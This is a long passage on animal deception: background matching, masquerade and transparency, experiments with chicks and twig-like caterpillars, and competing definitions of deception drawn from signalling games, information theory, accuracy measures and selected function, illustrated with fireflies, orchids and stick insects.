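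In background matching, an animal resembles its surroundings in colour, brightness, texture or pattern, so a predator fails to detect it. Whether it matches depends on the viewer's eyes. Font gives the example of crab spiders that ambush insects on white and yellow flowers. To people, a European species and an Australian one both match the petals. But honeybees also see ultraviolet light, which the Australian spider reflects much more strongly than the petals do. Honeybees visit flowers with the Australian spider more readily than flowers without it, so the spider acts as a lure even though it looks camouflaged to people.

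Disruptive coloration hides an animal's shape by making its edges harder to find. Bold, contrasting patches at the margin of the body break up the outline. *Disruptive coloration and background pattern matching* (2005) describes a field test with artificial moths, each with patterned wings and a dead mealworm for a body. Patterns on the outline protected the mealworms from wild birds better than background matching alone, and strong contrast increased the protection.

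A transparent animal lets the viewer see what is behind it. The butterfly *Greta oto* has see-through wings, although its body is opaque.

Masquerade is resemblance to a particular object that doesn't interest the viewer, such as a twig, a leaf, a stone or a bird dropping. The viewer can detect the animal and still misidentify it. Predators use masquerade too. Rubin and Kawahara cite an experiment in which ghost mantises, which look like dead leaves, caught more crickets if the crickets had already met dead leaves and found them harmless.

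### Chicks, twigs and caterpillars

A bird that overlooks a caterpillar and a bird that takes it for a twig both leave it alone, so an observer can't easily tell which has happened. In *Masquerade*, Skelhorn, Rowland and colleagues (2010) separated the two explanations by varying what the birds knew about twigs while showing them all the same caterpillars.

The researchers divided day-old domestic chicks into three groups. One group saw natural hawthorn branches, one saw hawthorn branches wrapped in purple thread, and one saw only an empty arena. Each chick then encountered either a twig-like caterpillar, of the brimstone moth or the early thorn moth, or a hawthorn twig of about the same size. The caterpillars and twigs lay in the open on a plain background.

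| Earlier experience | Prediction if chicks fail to see the caterpillar | Prediction if chicks take it for a twig | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural branches | Same as the other groups | Slower to attack | Slower to attack |
| Branches in purple thread | Same as the other groups | Quicker to attack | Quicker to attack |
| Empty arena | Same as the other groups | Quicker to attack | Quicker to attack |

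The chicks that knew natural twigs also handled the caterpillars for longer. The caterpillars were equally visible to all three groups, so a failure to see them can't explain the difference. The thread changed how a branch looked but kept its shape and smell, so the chicks must have been responding at least partly to colour or surface pattern. NeuroDojo's *Hiding in plain sight* (2010) suggests testing this further by wrapping the caterpillars in purple thread as well. Chicks that had met purple branches should then hesitate, and chicks that had met natural ones should attack at once.

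Graeme Ruxton, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Glasgow's *Why nature’s way of avoiding detection is smarter than first appears* (2010) that chicks generally peck at most things around them. They therefore learn to leave twigs alone. This makes it more plausible that a chick classes the caterpillar as a useless object, rather than simply not reacting to it.

The measured effect was a delay, which is weaker than a refusal. A chick that hesitates and then pecks may be unsure what it has found. In a wood with other food available, the same hesitation might make a bird move on. NeuroDojo also points out that the researchers refrigerated the caterpillars to reduce their movement, and a wriggling caterpillar would be harder to mistake for a twig. Denim and Tweed's *Masquerading caterpillars hide in plain sight* adds that the experiment doesn't rule out that the same shape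 and colour also make caterpillars harder to spot in nature.

Later work supports both misidentification and this second benefit. In *Context-dependent misclassification of masquerading prey*, Skelhorn and Ruxton found that looking like a twig protected caterpillars more in places where the chicks had met twigs before. In *Mimicking multiple models* (2011), they studied the American peppered moth, whose caterpillars develop different appearances on different trees, and showed for the first time that a species could benefit from both masquerade and hiding.

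Posture also matters. *The antipredator benefits of postural camouflage in peppered moth caterpillars* describes an experiment in which each of 32 chicks searched a willow branch with eight twigs and one caterpillar, three times in a row. Half the chicks got caterpillars resting at an angle like a twig, and half got caterpillars lying flat. The first group more often pecked a twig before finding the caterpillar. These chicks treated twigs as possible food, which is the opposite of the mistake in the 2010 experiment. This shows that they had trouble telling the two apart, but not whether they had looked at the caterpillar and dismissed it or hadn't yet noticed it.

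The 2010 experiment took place indoors with inexperienced birds. A field experiment from 2025, *Functional and evolutionary synergy of trait components*, used wild birds and paper-like artificial wings with a mealworm as the body. The researchers pinned the wings to brown bark. The wings were leaf green, bark-coloured or an unnatural blue, and each colour came in two leaf shapes and a rectangle. Green wings stand out on bark, so background matching can't be the reason if they survive well. Leaf colour and leaf shape together gave more protection than their separate effects would predict.

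If masquerade works by misidentification, a caterpillar that looks like a twig should be safer where twigs are common, because birds there will have learned to ignore twigs. As with hoverflies and wasps, the benefit should also shrink as the caterpillars become more common relative to the twigs. A moth that goes unseen against bark doesn't depend on birds having learned anything about bark.

### Failure of awareness and mistaken identification

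In 1976 Vane-Wright described the difference between camouflage and mimicry as one between "failure of awareness" and "mistaken identification". Font adopts this distinction. A bird that hasn't distinguished a moth from the bark hasn't identified it as anything, so Font excludes background matching from mimicry but includes masquerade.

Font also reports a comparison with statistical errors, in which mimicry typically causes a false alarm, where the receiver detects something that isn't there, and camouflage causes a miss. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the same event can be both. A bird that takes a stick insect for a twig has wrongly detected a twig and missed an insect. To apply Vane-Wright's distinction, researchers need to know whether the bird noticed the object and, if so, what it took it for.

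It can be hard to discover whether a predator has failed to notice an animal or has mistaken it for something else. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* discusses cuttlefish that change their skin to resemble smooth or mottled rocks. A predator might notice a cuttlefish but think it is a rock, or it might see only a rocky seabed. *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* describes a sea slug that feeds among toxic algae and has flaps of skin like the algae's filaments. Some biologists call it a Batesian mimic, but it could equally be a masquerader, depending on whether fish avoid the algae as poisonous or ignore them as uninteresting.

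Artiga and Paternotte count an animal as deceptive if it causes a receiver to form a false representation or to keep one it already has. If the animal only prevents the receiver from forming a true representation, they call this hiding the truth and don't count it as deception. On this view, background matching is only sometimes deceptive. If a bird represents something like "there is no prey around", a hidden moth helps maintain that false representation. If the bird has no view about prey on the trunk, the moth only keeps it ignorant.

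In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis analyse animal deception using signalling games, which are mathematical models in which a sender gives a signal, a receiver responds, and each gets a payoff. A receiver that meets a mimic seems to learn something true, that it is facing either the real thing or a mimic, so it is puzzling how the signal could mislead it. Fallis and Lewis propose an account of what signals mean that explains how the receiver is misled.

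Applying such a model to a stick insect requires an honest sender for the insect to imitate, and a twig seems a poor candidate. According to Artiga and Paternotte, Fallis and Lewis treat twigs as "degenerate senders" with "constant interests". In mathematics, a degenerate case is an extreme one that technically fits a definition but lacks most of what makes the definition interesting, such as a triangle whose corners all lie on one line. A twig always gives the same "signal" and is no better or worse off whatever the bird does. The stick insect gives that signal too, but does much better if the bird leaves.

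Artiga and Paternotte object that stick insects, like branches, don't send signals. A twig's appearance is only a cue. The philosopher Vladimir Krstić likewise argues that signalling accounts fail when the deceiver sends no signal. Fallis and Lewis can reply that calling a twig a sender does no harm if the model correctly describes what the bird does and what each party gains. Either way, the bird's best policy towards twig-shaped things depends on how many of them are insects.

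The approach has more trouble with hiding. If a twig can be a degenerate sender, so can a patch of bark, and then a moth on a trunk and a stick insect on a branch get the same description, in which the insect looks like something worthless and the bird moves on. A game that includes only signals, actions and payoffs does not represent whether the bird picked out an object from the background.

### A moth, a stick insect and a transparent butterfly

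The moth on bark is the clearest case of failure of awareness, so for Font it isn't a mimic. For Artiga and Paternotte, whether the moth deceives depends on the bird. A woodpecker that has searched the trunk and given up may represent it as empty, whereas a bird flying past with nest material probably represents nothing about moths. The same moth could deceive the first bird and only escape the notice of the second. Its evolutionary history may not settle whether its pattern is for deceiving birds or for escaping their notice, since selection favoured moths that birds left alone, whatever the birds represented.

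Researchers could test whether camouflage misleads birds or only hides moths from them by watching where the birds search next. Birds that fail to find hidden moths on a trunk are treating it as empty if they then avoid it for a while, as they avoid trunks that really are empty. If the failed search does not affect where they look next, there is little reason to think they falsely represent the trunk as empty.

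If a bird looks straight at a stick insect and takes it for a twig, the insect deceives the bird on all three accounts. The bird misidentifies the insect, as Font requires, and represents it falsely, as Artiga and Paternotte require, while Fallis and Lewis can treat the real twig as the honest sender. But the same insect in a dense tangle of twigs may go unnoticed, like the moth, so it is better to classify encounters than species.

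The transparent butterfly is the hardest of the three cases. Artiga and Paternotte leave it undecided because its wings don't copy the background, yet they make the bird see what it would have seen if the wings weren't there. The moth's wing looks like bark where there is no bark, whereas a leaf seen through the butterfly's wing really is there. The bird goes wrong only if it concludes that nothing is in front of the leaf, which is the same kind of error as concluding that a trunk is empty. So the butterfly, like the moth, can produce a false representation, but it may lack the partial copy that Artiga and Paternotte require of a deceiver. They exclude disruptive coloration from mimicry for a similar reason, since it breaks up an outline without copying anything.

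The opaque body complicates this, because a bird might see the body but not the transparent wings, and mistake it for a bit of dead stem. Transparency would then contribute to a misidentification.

### Whether withholding information can deceive

Artiga and Paternotte remark that how one classifies background matching doesn't seem to matter much. The principle used to classify it matters more, because that principle also applies to animals that stay silent. Many birds and mammals call when they find food, but sometimes an animal that has found some stays silent, for instance when the others are unlikely to discover it.

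In their earlier paper, Artiga and Paternotte allowed for such cases by including traits whose function is to make a receiver fail to acquire information. They later dropped this clause, explaining that they had only meant that some people might consider such a failure enough for deception. Without some restriction, the clause covers too much. A mouse that stays in its hole prevents an owl from learning where it is, but it would be odd to say that the mouse deceives the owl.

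But silence can also produce an error, if listeners have come to expect a call. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a monkey out of sight has found food, and that monkeys in its group call at 90% of their finds. If it stays silent, the chance that it has food falls to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7),

or about 4%. A listener that responds accordingly will be nearly certain there is no food, and if the silent monkey is eating, it will be badly wrong. In a group that calls at only 20% of finds, silence lowers the chance from 30% to about 26%, which leaves listeners almost where they started. The two silent monkeys do exactly the same thing, but only the first produces much of an error.

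The same figures apply to a bird searching a trunk, if it would spot 90% of moths in one wood and 20% in another. A bird used to conspicuous moths will take an apparently bare trunk as strong evidence that there is nothing to eat, so an unfamiliar, well-camouflaged moth will mislead it. A bird used to well-camouflaged moths learns little from an apparently bare trunk, so it isn't misled even though it fails to find the moth.

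## Definitions based on misinformation and sender benefit

Several definitions of deception require that the receiver become surer of something false and that the sender benefit from this. The receiver might be a bird that sees a bare-looking trunk and wrongly concludes that there are no moths on it, or a monkey that wrongly concludes from silence that nobody has found food. None of these definitions requires the sender to intend anything.

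### From meaning to probability

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed a single definition of deception for people and other animals. Deception occurs when a receiver registers (or believes) something, *Y*, that comes from a sender, and the sender benefits when the receiver acts appropriately towards *Y* (or desires that it should). The action is appropriate because *Y* means *X*, but *X* is false. The definition includes fireflies by using "registers" and "benefits", and people by using "believes" and "desires".

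The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki defined deception without mental terms in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005). On their definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers *Y* from a signaller and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if *Y* meant *X*, but *X* is false. A capuchin's hiccup call at a banana platform meets this definition when there is no predator nearby. The call is *Y*, and the presence of a predator on the ground is *X*. Listeners flee, as they should from a predator, and the caller gets the banana. The definition doesn't require any harm to the receiver.

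The capuchin's mistaken alarm at a peccary is a problem for this definition. If the caller happened to benefit when the others fled, the call would meet every condition for deception.

It is also hard to define what a signal means. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, call a signal reliable if some feature of it consistently correlates with something about the signaller or its environment, and receivers benefit from knowing about that. They expect signals to be reliable on average at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. But "reliable" here only means that receivers do better overall by responding to the signal than by ignoring it. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, point out that in some species most alarm calls are false. Listeners may still do well to flee, since ignoring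 one real predator could kill them. So an alarm call can't get the meaning "predator" from a predator usually being present.

In *Signals* (2008 draft, published as a book in 2010), Skyrms replaces questions about meaning with questions about probability. The framework is meant to apply even to bacteria, so a receiver need not consciously estimate the probabilities. Birch explains in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that Skyrms treats them as frequencies in a population. If one in five flashes of a certain kind comes from a predator, the probability of a predator given that flash is 0.20.

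The information that a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* is

*I*(*m*, *q*) = log₂(*P*(*q*|*m*)/*P*(*q*)),

where *P*(*q*) is the probability of *q* before the signal and *P*(*q*|*m*) is its probability after it. The unit is the bit. A signal that doubles the probability of a state carries 1 bit about it, one that halves the probability carries −1 bit, and one that leaves it unchanged carries none. If the signal rules the state out, the value is minus infinity.

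Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. He calls it deception when a sender systematically sends such a signal and this benefits the sender and harms the receiver. The sender benefits if it does better than it would have done had the receiver known the true state for certain, and the receiver is harmed if it does worse than it would have done with that knowledge.

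### How a flash changes the odds

Suppose a *Photinus* male flashes over a patch of grass. Nine times out of ten, no female is there to answer. Otherwise, either a mate or a hunting *Photuris* female is there, and both always flash back in exactly the same way. These numbers are invented and much more favorable to the male than Lloyd's field count, in which eleven of thirteen answers came from predators.

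| Who is in the grass | Before a flash | After a flash | Information in the flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0.90 | 0 | −∞ |
| Mate | 0.08 | 0.80 | 3.32 bits |
| Predator | 0.02 | 0.20 | 3.32 bits |

Both kinds of female give the flash, and it makes each ten times as likely, an increase of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Because both probabilities rise by the same factor, a mate is still four times as likely as a predator after the flash.

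By Skyrms's test, even a real mate's flash is misinformation, because it raises the probability of a predator from 0.02 to 0.20 when there is no predator. It isn't deception, though, because the female gains nothing from the male's uncertainty. He would have approached anyway if he had known for certain that she was a mate. A *Photuris* female does gain from a male's uncertainty, since he would stay away if he recognised her, and he may be killed if he approaches.

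So Skyrms's definition gives the expected answer in both cases, but the misinformation condition doesn't help tell them apart, because every answering flash meets it. When the flash comes from a predator, it also raises the male's probability that a predator is present from 0.02 to 0.20. It is odd for a deceptive signal to make the truth ten times as probable to the receiver.

### Starting after the answer

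The result changes if the calculation starts later. Suppose that predators are as common as mates and that both always answer, but that only a quarter of the predators get the delay right, while all the mates do. An answer is then equally likely to come from a mate or a predator. The probability that it comes from a mate and is correctly timed is 0.5, and the probability that it comes from a predator and is correctly timed is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Predators therefore give 0.125/0.625, or 0.20, of the correctly timed answers.

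| Who is in the grass | Before any answer | After an answer | After noting that the timing is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Mate | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Predator | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The male ends up with the same probabilities as in the first example. But if the sender is a predator, the last step has lowered the probability he assigns to the true state from 0.50 to 0.20, a change of −1.32 bits. The only false state still possible, that she is a mate, has gained 0.68 bits. This is misleading by any reasonable measure.

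Both verdicts apply to the same flash. Compared with the time before any answer, the predator's correctly timed flash raised the probability of the truth from 0.08 to 0.20, a gain of 1.32 bits. The answer itself contributed 2.64 bits by revealing that there was a firefly in the grass, and its timing subtracted 1.32 bits by disguising which kind. A definition that compares the receiver's probabilities before and after a signal therefore has to specify what the receiver already knew and which feature of the sender's behaviour counts as the signal.

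A good reason to prefer the later baseline is that the predator imitates the timing, and the male could have identified her with certainty if she had got it wrong. The drawback is that the measured misinformation shrinks as more predators time their answers correctly. If a share *s* of them do, the probability that a correctly timed answer came from a predator is *s*/(1 + *s*). At *s* = 1 this is 0.5, the same as before the male noted the timing, so perfect imitation by every predator would not count as misinformation.

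### Measuring inaccuracy

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but they reject his definitions of both "misleading" and "benefits".

Their main counterexample is a shell game. A performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and a player turns over the third cup and finds nothing. The probability that the ball is under each cup was 1/3, and is now 1/2 for each of the first two cups and 0 for the third. By Skyrms's test, finding the third cup empty misleads the player, because it makes the other wrong cup more likely, even though the player has only learned where the ball isn't.

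Skyrms's test can also classify each of two steps as misinformation even though together they bring the player closer to the truth. Suppose the ball is under the first cup. One piece of evidence moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and a second piece then moves them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each step raises the probability of one wrong cup, so each counts as misinformation. Yet over both steps, the probability of the right cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while that of each wrong cup falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

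Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's whole set of probabilities less accurate. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the true state. The Brier rule adds up the squared differences between each probability and the truth (1 for the true state, 0 for the others). Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the rules because every proposed measure classifies their examples the same way.

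The measures also give the same result for the predator's flash in the first firefly example. The flash raises the probability of the true state and lowers the Brier score from 1.78 to 1.28 (lower is more accurate). Fallis and Lewis accept that it follows that a *Photuris* female's flash is not deceptive at equilibrium, although they admit that it seems deceptive and call it sneaky.

On this account, the first *Photuris* females to imitate the flash deceived males. Males then had no reason to associate the flash with predators, so the flash moved the probability of a predator to zero when one was there. Later generations of males adapted to the risk, and the essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes the predator's flash by then as "priced in". *Photinus macdermotti* males that land short of an answering light and walk the rest of the way behave as if they allow for the risk.

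A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* gives a case in which the measures give different results. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west, and asks a witness. Two-thirds of witnesses are honest, and the rest point directly away from the object. The object is in the north, and a dishonest witness says it's in the south. The probability of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, since the searcher knows some witnesses lie, so on the logarithmic rule the witness has not misled anyone. But the probability of south rises to 2/3, the searcher walks the wrong way, and the Brier score gets worse, from 0.75 to 0.89. The Brier rule gives the more sensible answer here, so Fallis and Lewis can't always remain neutral between the rules.

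The same comment suggests looking at how a signal changes the receiver's estimate of what an action is worth. Suppose mating is worth 10 to the male firefly and death is worth −20. Before the flash, flying down to the grass has an expected value of 0.08 × 10 − 0.02 × 20, or 0.4. After it, the value is 4. If a predator is waiting, the true value is −20, so his estimate has moved in the wrong direction even though he has allowed for predators. This fits the intuition that he has fallen for a trick, but it brings back the problem with the shell game. Turning over the empty cup also raises the expected value of choosing the remaining wrong cup, which is actually worth nothing.

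### Benefits that explain the signal

The requirement that the sender benefit is supposed to exclude accidents, because selection or learning will maintain a behaviour if the sender benefits from misleading receivers. Fallis and Lewis argue that Skyrms's comparison with full knowledge doesn't guarantee that the benefit comes from misleading them.

In an imaginary species, the male chooses where to mate and the female signals her type. In one version of this example, an amphibious female gets no benefit if the male knows her type. She gets a benefit of 4 from a signal that mostly comes from terrestrial females, and 12 from a signal that both types use equally often. The terrestrial signal is better for her than full disclosure, so using it counts as deception on Skyrms's definition. But it brings her less than her average of 4.5 across the signals she uses. That makes it a poor choice that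 selection would make rarer, so she may have misled the male only by mistake.

Fallis and Lewis think deception can still persist at equilibrium, and they illustrate this with a second version of the game, which Skyrms also used. This version has three equally common types of female. Each pair in the table gives the female's payoff, then the male's.

| Female | Mating on dry land | Mating in the water | Mating on the beach |
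|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females each give their own type's signal seven times out of nine and the other type's signal twice. When an amphibious female gives the terrestrial signal, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9. He takes her to the beach because a guaranteed payoff of 8 there is better than a 7/9 chance of 10 on dry land. She gets 10, her highest possible payoff, and nobody can do better by changing strategy alone.

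This example is less convincing than Fallis and Lewis suggest. If the female had signalled only that she was either terrestrial or amphibious, the male would still have chosen the beach, so the misleading part of the signal makes no difference to what he does. On their account, her signal is still deceptive, but the flash that lures a male firefly to his death is not.

Fallis and Lewis also drop Skyrms's requirement that the receiver be harmed. Harm to the receiver does not explain why the sender keeps signalling, and people often deceive others to help them. The requirement would also exclude conservationists' puffin decoys if the puffins that land among them are better off.

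Gregory McWhirter bases his definition of deception on a sender's departure from common usage. A sender misuses a signal if the true state is more likely, and some false state less likely, when the signal comes from that sender than when it comes from an average member of the population. A receiver that knows only the average will then underestimate the probability of the true state. If all the fireflies that answer a male count as one population, a *Photuris* female misuses the flash even at equilibrium, because an average answering flash has a 0.20 chance of coming from a predator and hers certainly does. But a real mate also misuses the flash by this definition, since her flash certainly comes from a mate and an average one has only a 0.80 chance of doing so. McWhirter also adopts Skyrms's benefit condition, which again has to distinguish the predator from the mate.

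Fallis and Lewis object that a whole population can deceive in the same way, as the amphibious females do, without anyone departing from the average. They also describe a sender that uses a signal more selectively than everyone else, which can count as misuse even when the signal makes the receiver's probabilities more accurate.

Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes that a use of a signal is deceptive if it would undermine the signal by becoming more common. This definition fits Brower's starlings, which stopped avoiding banded mealworms when nine-tenths of the banded mealworms were edible mimics. It doesn't fit the amphibious females, which could give the terrestrial signal every time without changing the male's best response. It also classifies some honest signals as deceptive. If amphibious females used their own signal honestly more than eight times in nine, males would become confident enough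 to choose the water, and the females would no longer get trips to the beach.

### Deceptive signals in a fair arrangement

Skyrms's definition also classifies some cooperation between sender and receiver as deceptive. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez treats the two as jointly building a communication channel from which they want different things. The question is then how well the whole channel serves each of them.

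For the same three types of female, Martínez describes a compromise. Terrestrial females mate on the beach 70% of the time and on dry land otherwise. Amphibious females mate in the water 70% of the time and on the beach otherwise. Aquatic females always mate in the water. Females average 7.3 and males 9.3. Each average is halfway between that sex's best and worst results among the arrangements where neither sex can do better without the other doing worse.

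Suppose each female achieves this by signalling where the pair will mate. When an amphibious female gives the beach signal, the probability that she is amphibious falls from 0.33 to 0.30. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if the male knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10, so the signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. Martínez adds that it is misleading on the logarithmic, Brier and spherical measures of inaccuracy. Fallis and Lewis can't easily dismiss it as an accident, since the beach signal gives her five times as much as the water signal, so selection would make it more common.

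Martínez doesn't reject the definition, but argues that it is misleading to say such a female manipulates the male. In a different equilibrium of the same game, the male gets his maximum in every encounter because he never agrees to the beach. By the same reasoning, he would be manipulating her by withholding an action she wants.

This is a good reason to separate deception from exploitation, but a weaker reason to deny that the signal deceives. Two poker players can have a fair game under agreed rules that allow bluffing, but a successful bluff still deceives. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* similarly distinguishes signals shaped to reflect what matters for the receiver's decision from signals shaped to control that decision. The fireflies also have much less to cooperate about. In the imaginary species, both males and females always do better by mating than by not mating, whereas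 a *Photuris* female succeeds by killing the *Photinus* male.

### "Mate or predator"

If both mates and predators give the flash, perhaps it means "mate or predator". In that case a predator's flash is true, and Searcy and Nowicki's condition that *X* be false is never met.

Birch shows that this follows from Skyrms's own account of what a signal means. For Skyrms, a signal's propositional content, the claim it makes, is that the world is in one of the states the signal doesn't rule out. In the first firefly example, the flash rules out only "no one", so its content is "mate or predator". A signal's content would be false only if the signal were sent in a state it rules out. But a signal rules out a state only if it is never sent in that state, so no signal could ever be false.

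The same reasoning would make human lies impossible. As Skyrms and Barrett point out, "wolf" would mean "there is a wolf, or a boy is fooling you", so a boy who cried "wolf" when there was none would be telling the truth. They propose deriving a signal's content only from situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. A *Photinus* female that is ready to mate and a *Photinus* male both benefit if he finds her, so the flash means that a receptive *Photinus* female is there. The flash is false when a *Photuris* female gives it. Its meaning stays the same however often predators use it, just as a brand name keeps its meaning even if vendors of fake handbags account for most of its use.

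This proposal works well for several other mimics. A wasp and a bird both benefit if the bird stays away, so a hoverfly's bands can falsely carry the same meaning as the wasp's. A female bee and a male bee both benefit if he finds her by her scent, so an orchid's imitation of that scent can be false too. The proposal doesn't help with a frogfish's bait, because the small fish that the bait resembles has no interest in attracting predators. Skyrms and Barrett accept that their proposal does not account for meaning where there is no common interest.

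Birch instead takes a signal's content to be the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. Skyrms and Barrett object that the nearest such arrangement may be far from what the animals do. In their example, senders use one signal for both state 1 and state 2. In state 3 they use two other signals, one 51% of the time and the other 49%. The nearest separating equilibrium could assign the rarer of these two signals to state 2, so by Birch's definition it would mean state 2 even though senders use it only in state 3.

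Nicholas Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao base a signal's content on the benefits that keep the signal in use. Skyrms and Barrett apply this to fireflies. The sender benefits from the flash both when she is a *Photinus* ready to mate and when she is a *Photuris* ready to eat, but the receiver benefits only in the first case. The content includes only states in which both benefit, so the flash again means that a *Photinus* female is ready to mate.

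The philosopher Ruth Millikan reaches a similar answer by looking at the past successes that explain why a signalling system exists. On her account, a signal represents the conditions under which the receiver's response brought the benefits that selection favoured. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, argues that defining a signal's content by benefit alone makes it too specific. For example, a courtship display would mean "fertile male", even though the display does not depend on fertility and infertile males may perform it in the same way. Withrington therefore adds that a signal can represent only something that normally causes the sender to give it.

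Millikan's account implies that a *Photuris* female's flash isn't true, and Withrington agrees. Whether the flash is false is more controversial. Millikan's theory derives content from a history of cooperation between senders and receivers, and predatory *Photuris* females have no such history with *Photinus* males. If content requires that history, the predator's flash may not have the same content as a mate's flash, or any content that could be false, even though the male responds to both the same way.

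## Definitions based on a trait's selected function

Philosophers disagree about what a *Photuris* female's flash means to a *Photinus* male, but she fairly clearly answers him because earlier females that answered males of other species got more to eat. Artiga and Paternotte define deception by this kind of history. On their earlier definition, a state is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation in a receiver and it does so. The state can be almost anything, such as a flash, a wing pattern or an act of lying. Its function comes from selection or, for a lie, from the speaker's intention.

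Skyrms looked for misinformation in the flash itself, whereas this definition requires that the flash have the function of misinforming. This separates deception from error without referring to anyone's interests. The capuchin's mistaken call at the peccary isn't deceptive, even if the caller gained from it, because such calls don't have the function of misinforming.

Because functions depend on the past, a new trait can't deceive anyone at first. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse a signal. They call the result a kind of collective error, since the effect of the misuse doesn't yet explain why it is common. By the same reasoning, the first *Photuris* female to lure a *Photinus* male didn't deceive him, but her descendants do deceive males. Fallis and Lewis conclude the opposite in both cases, because they think the first males were misled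 and later ones had adjusted to the risk. It seems odd to say that the first male to die this way wasn't deceived, but on historical accounts no new trait has a function at first, including the first feathers that helped an animal to fly.

Artiga and Paternotte argue that a trait can have a function without spreading to a whole population or staying the same for long. They are replying to the possible objection that deceptive traits never last long enough to acquire a function, because receivers keep evolving better defences. Some male scorpionflies imitate females, so that other males give them insects meant as courtship gifts. The imitators then offer these insects to females. The trick would stop working if every male relied on it, but selection can keep it in the population while it is uncommon.

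### Whether orchids and stick insects send signals

Artiga and Paternotte's definition doesn't require a signal. *Heliconius* caterpillars eat passionflowers, and the butterflies avoid laying where there already seem to be eggs. Some passionflowers have structures that look like these eggs. The eggs didn't evolve to inform other butterflies, so the plant is copying a cue rather than a signal.

Under Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, a trait is a signal only if the receiver's response has also evolved. Artiga and Paternotte argue that mimics don't meet this condition, since a mimic succeeds "precisely when it fails to trigger an evolved response". They add that many theories of signalling require some common interest between sender and receiver, and that calling every mimic's appearance a signal would erase the distinction between signals and cues.

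This argument works well for stick insects. Birds ignore twigs because they aren't food, and twigs didn't evolve to signal that. The argument is much weaker for orchids. Male bees did evolve to respond to a female's scent, and the orchid exploits that response, just as a *Photuris* female exploits a male firefly's response to an answering flash. Yet in their later paper, Artiga and Paternotte count the flash as a signal but say the orchid's imitation of a female bee involves none. Both are signals if the response only has to have evolved for that kind of scent or flash, and neither is if it has to have evolved for that particular sender. The orchid releases its scent whether or not a bee is nearby, but that doesn't distinguish it from a female bee, which does the same and whose scent biologists call a signal.

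In *We Should Move On from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception*, Krstić (2023) argues that signal-based analyses can't explain deceivers that send no signals. He considers the functional definition the best available, partly because the main alternative defines deception as manipulation, which nobody has satisfactorily defined. He still thinks signal-based analyses have value, though not as general accounts of deception.

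Supporters of a definition based on benefit could answer him by replacing "signal" with "trait" in Searcy and Nowicki's conditions, which would then cover the stick insect with no other change. So the stick insect is a reason to stop requiring signals, but the definition can still require benefit.

### From white lies to animals

Artiga and Paternotte begin their case against requiring benefit with human lies, some of which help the listener and some of which harm the liar. They borrow a classification of lies from the economists Erat and Gneezy and extend it to animals.

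| Kind of deception | Deceiver | Receiver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Benefits | Is worse off | A *Photuris* female lures a male |
| Mutualistic | Benefits | Benefits | A person tells a lie that helps both parties |
| Altruistic | Is worse off | Benefits | A person pays a small price to tell a lie that helps someone else |
| Spiteful | Is worse off | Is worse off | A person spreads a damaging rumour and gets a reputation as a schemer |

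Some participants in Erat and Gneezy's study told altruistic lies, which cost them a little and helped someone else significantly. Artiga and Paternotte argue that if human deception can have any of these four outcomes, a definition that also covers animals shouldn't exclude three of them.

They couldn't find examples of the other three kinds in nature, so they invented some. In one, a few members of a species can detect an elusive predator that the rest miss, and they warn the others with an existing alarm call for a different danger. The listeners flee in a way suited to that other danger, which is still better than doing nothing, but the caller makes itself easier to find.

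Selection could favour such a call, even though it harms the caller, if the listeners are relatives. Suppose the call raises the caller's risk of death by 1 percentage point and lowers the risk for each of five half-siblings by 2 points. Half-siblings share a quarter of their genes by descent, so the benefit counts as 5 × 2 × ¼, or 2.5 points, which exceeds the caller's added risk of 1 point.

It is less clear that the call would remain deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte consider the objection that the call has come to mean "one of the two predators is close". They reply that the listeners' way of fleeing isn't adapted to the new predator. But if listeners survive the new predator because they flee, selection will also favour fleeing from it when they hear the call. After enough generations, both predators would explain why listeners flee, and the call would be a somewhat vague warning rather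 than a false one.

Artiga and Paternotte's hypothetical case of spite avoids this problem. Red fire ants sometimes kill queens that lack a certain gene. Artiga and Paternotte imagine ants that get other workers to do the killing by marking the queen with a chemical that normally identifies an intruder. The chemical might leak and harm the ant that uses it, and the workers would lose a related queen. The workers would be mistaken however often this happened, because the queen isn't an intruder.

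These cases show that deception without benefit to the deceiver is conceivable, but biologists could still choose to use the word more narrowly. In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) thinks everyday intuitions about a technical term matter little. He allows altruistic deception for the practical reason that if the definition excludes it, biologists won't look for it and will describe any examples they find in other terms.

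### The pied babbler's purr call

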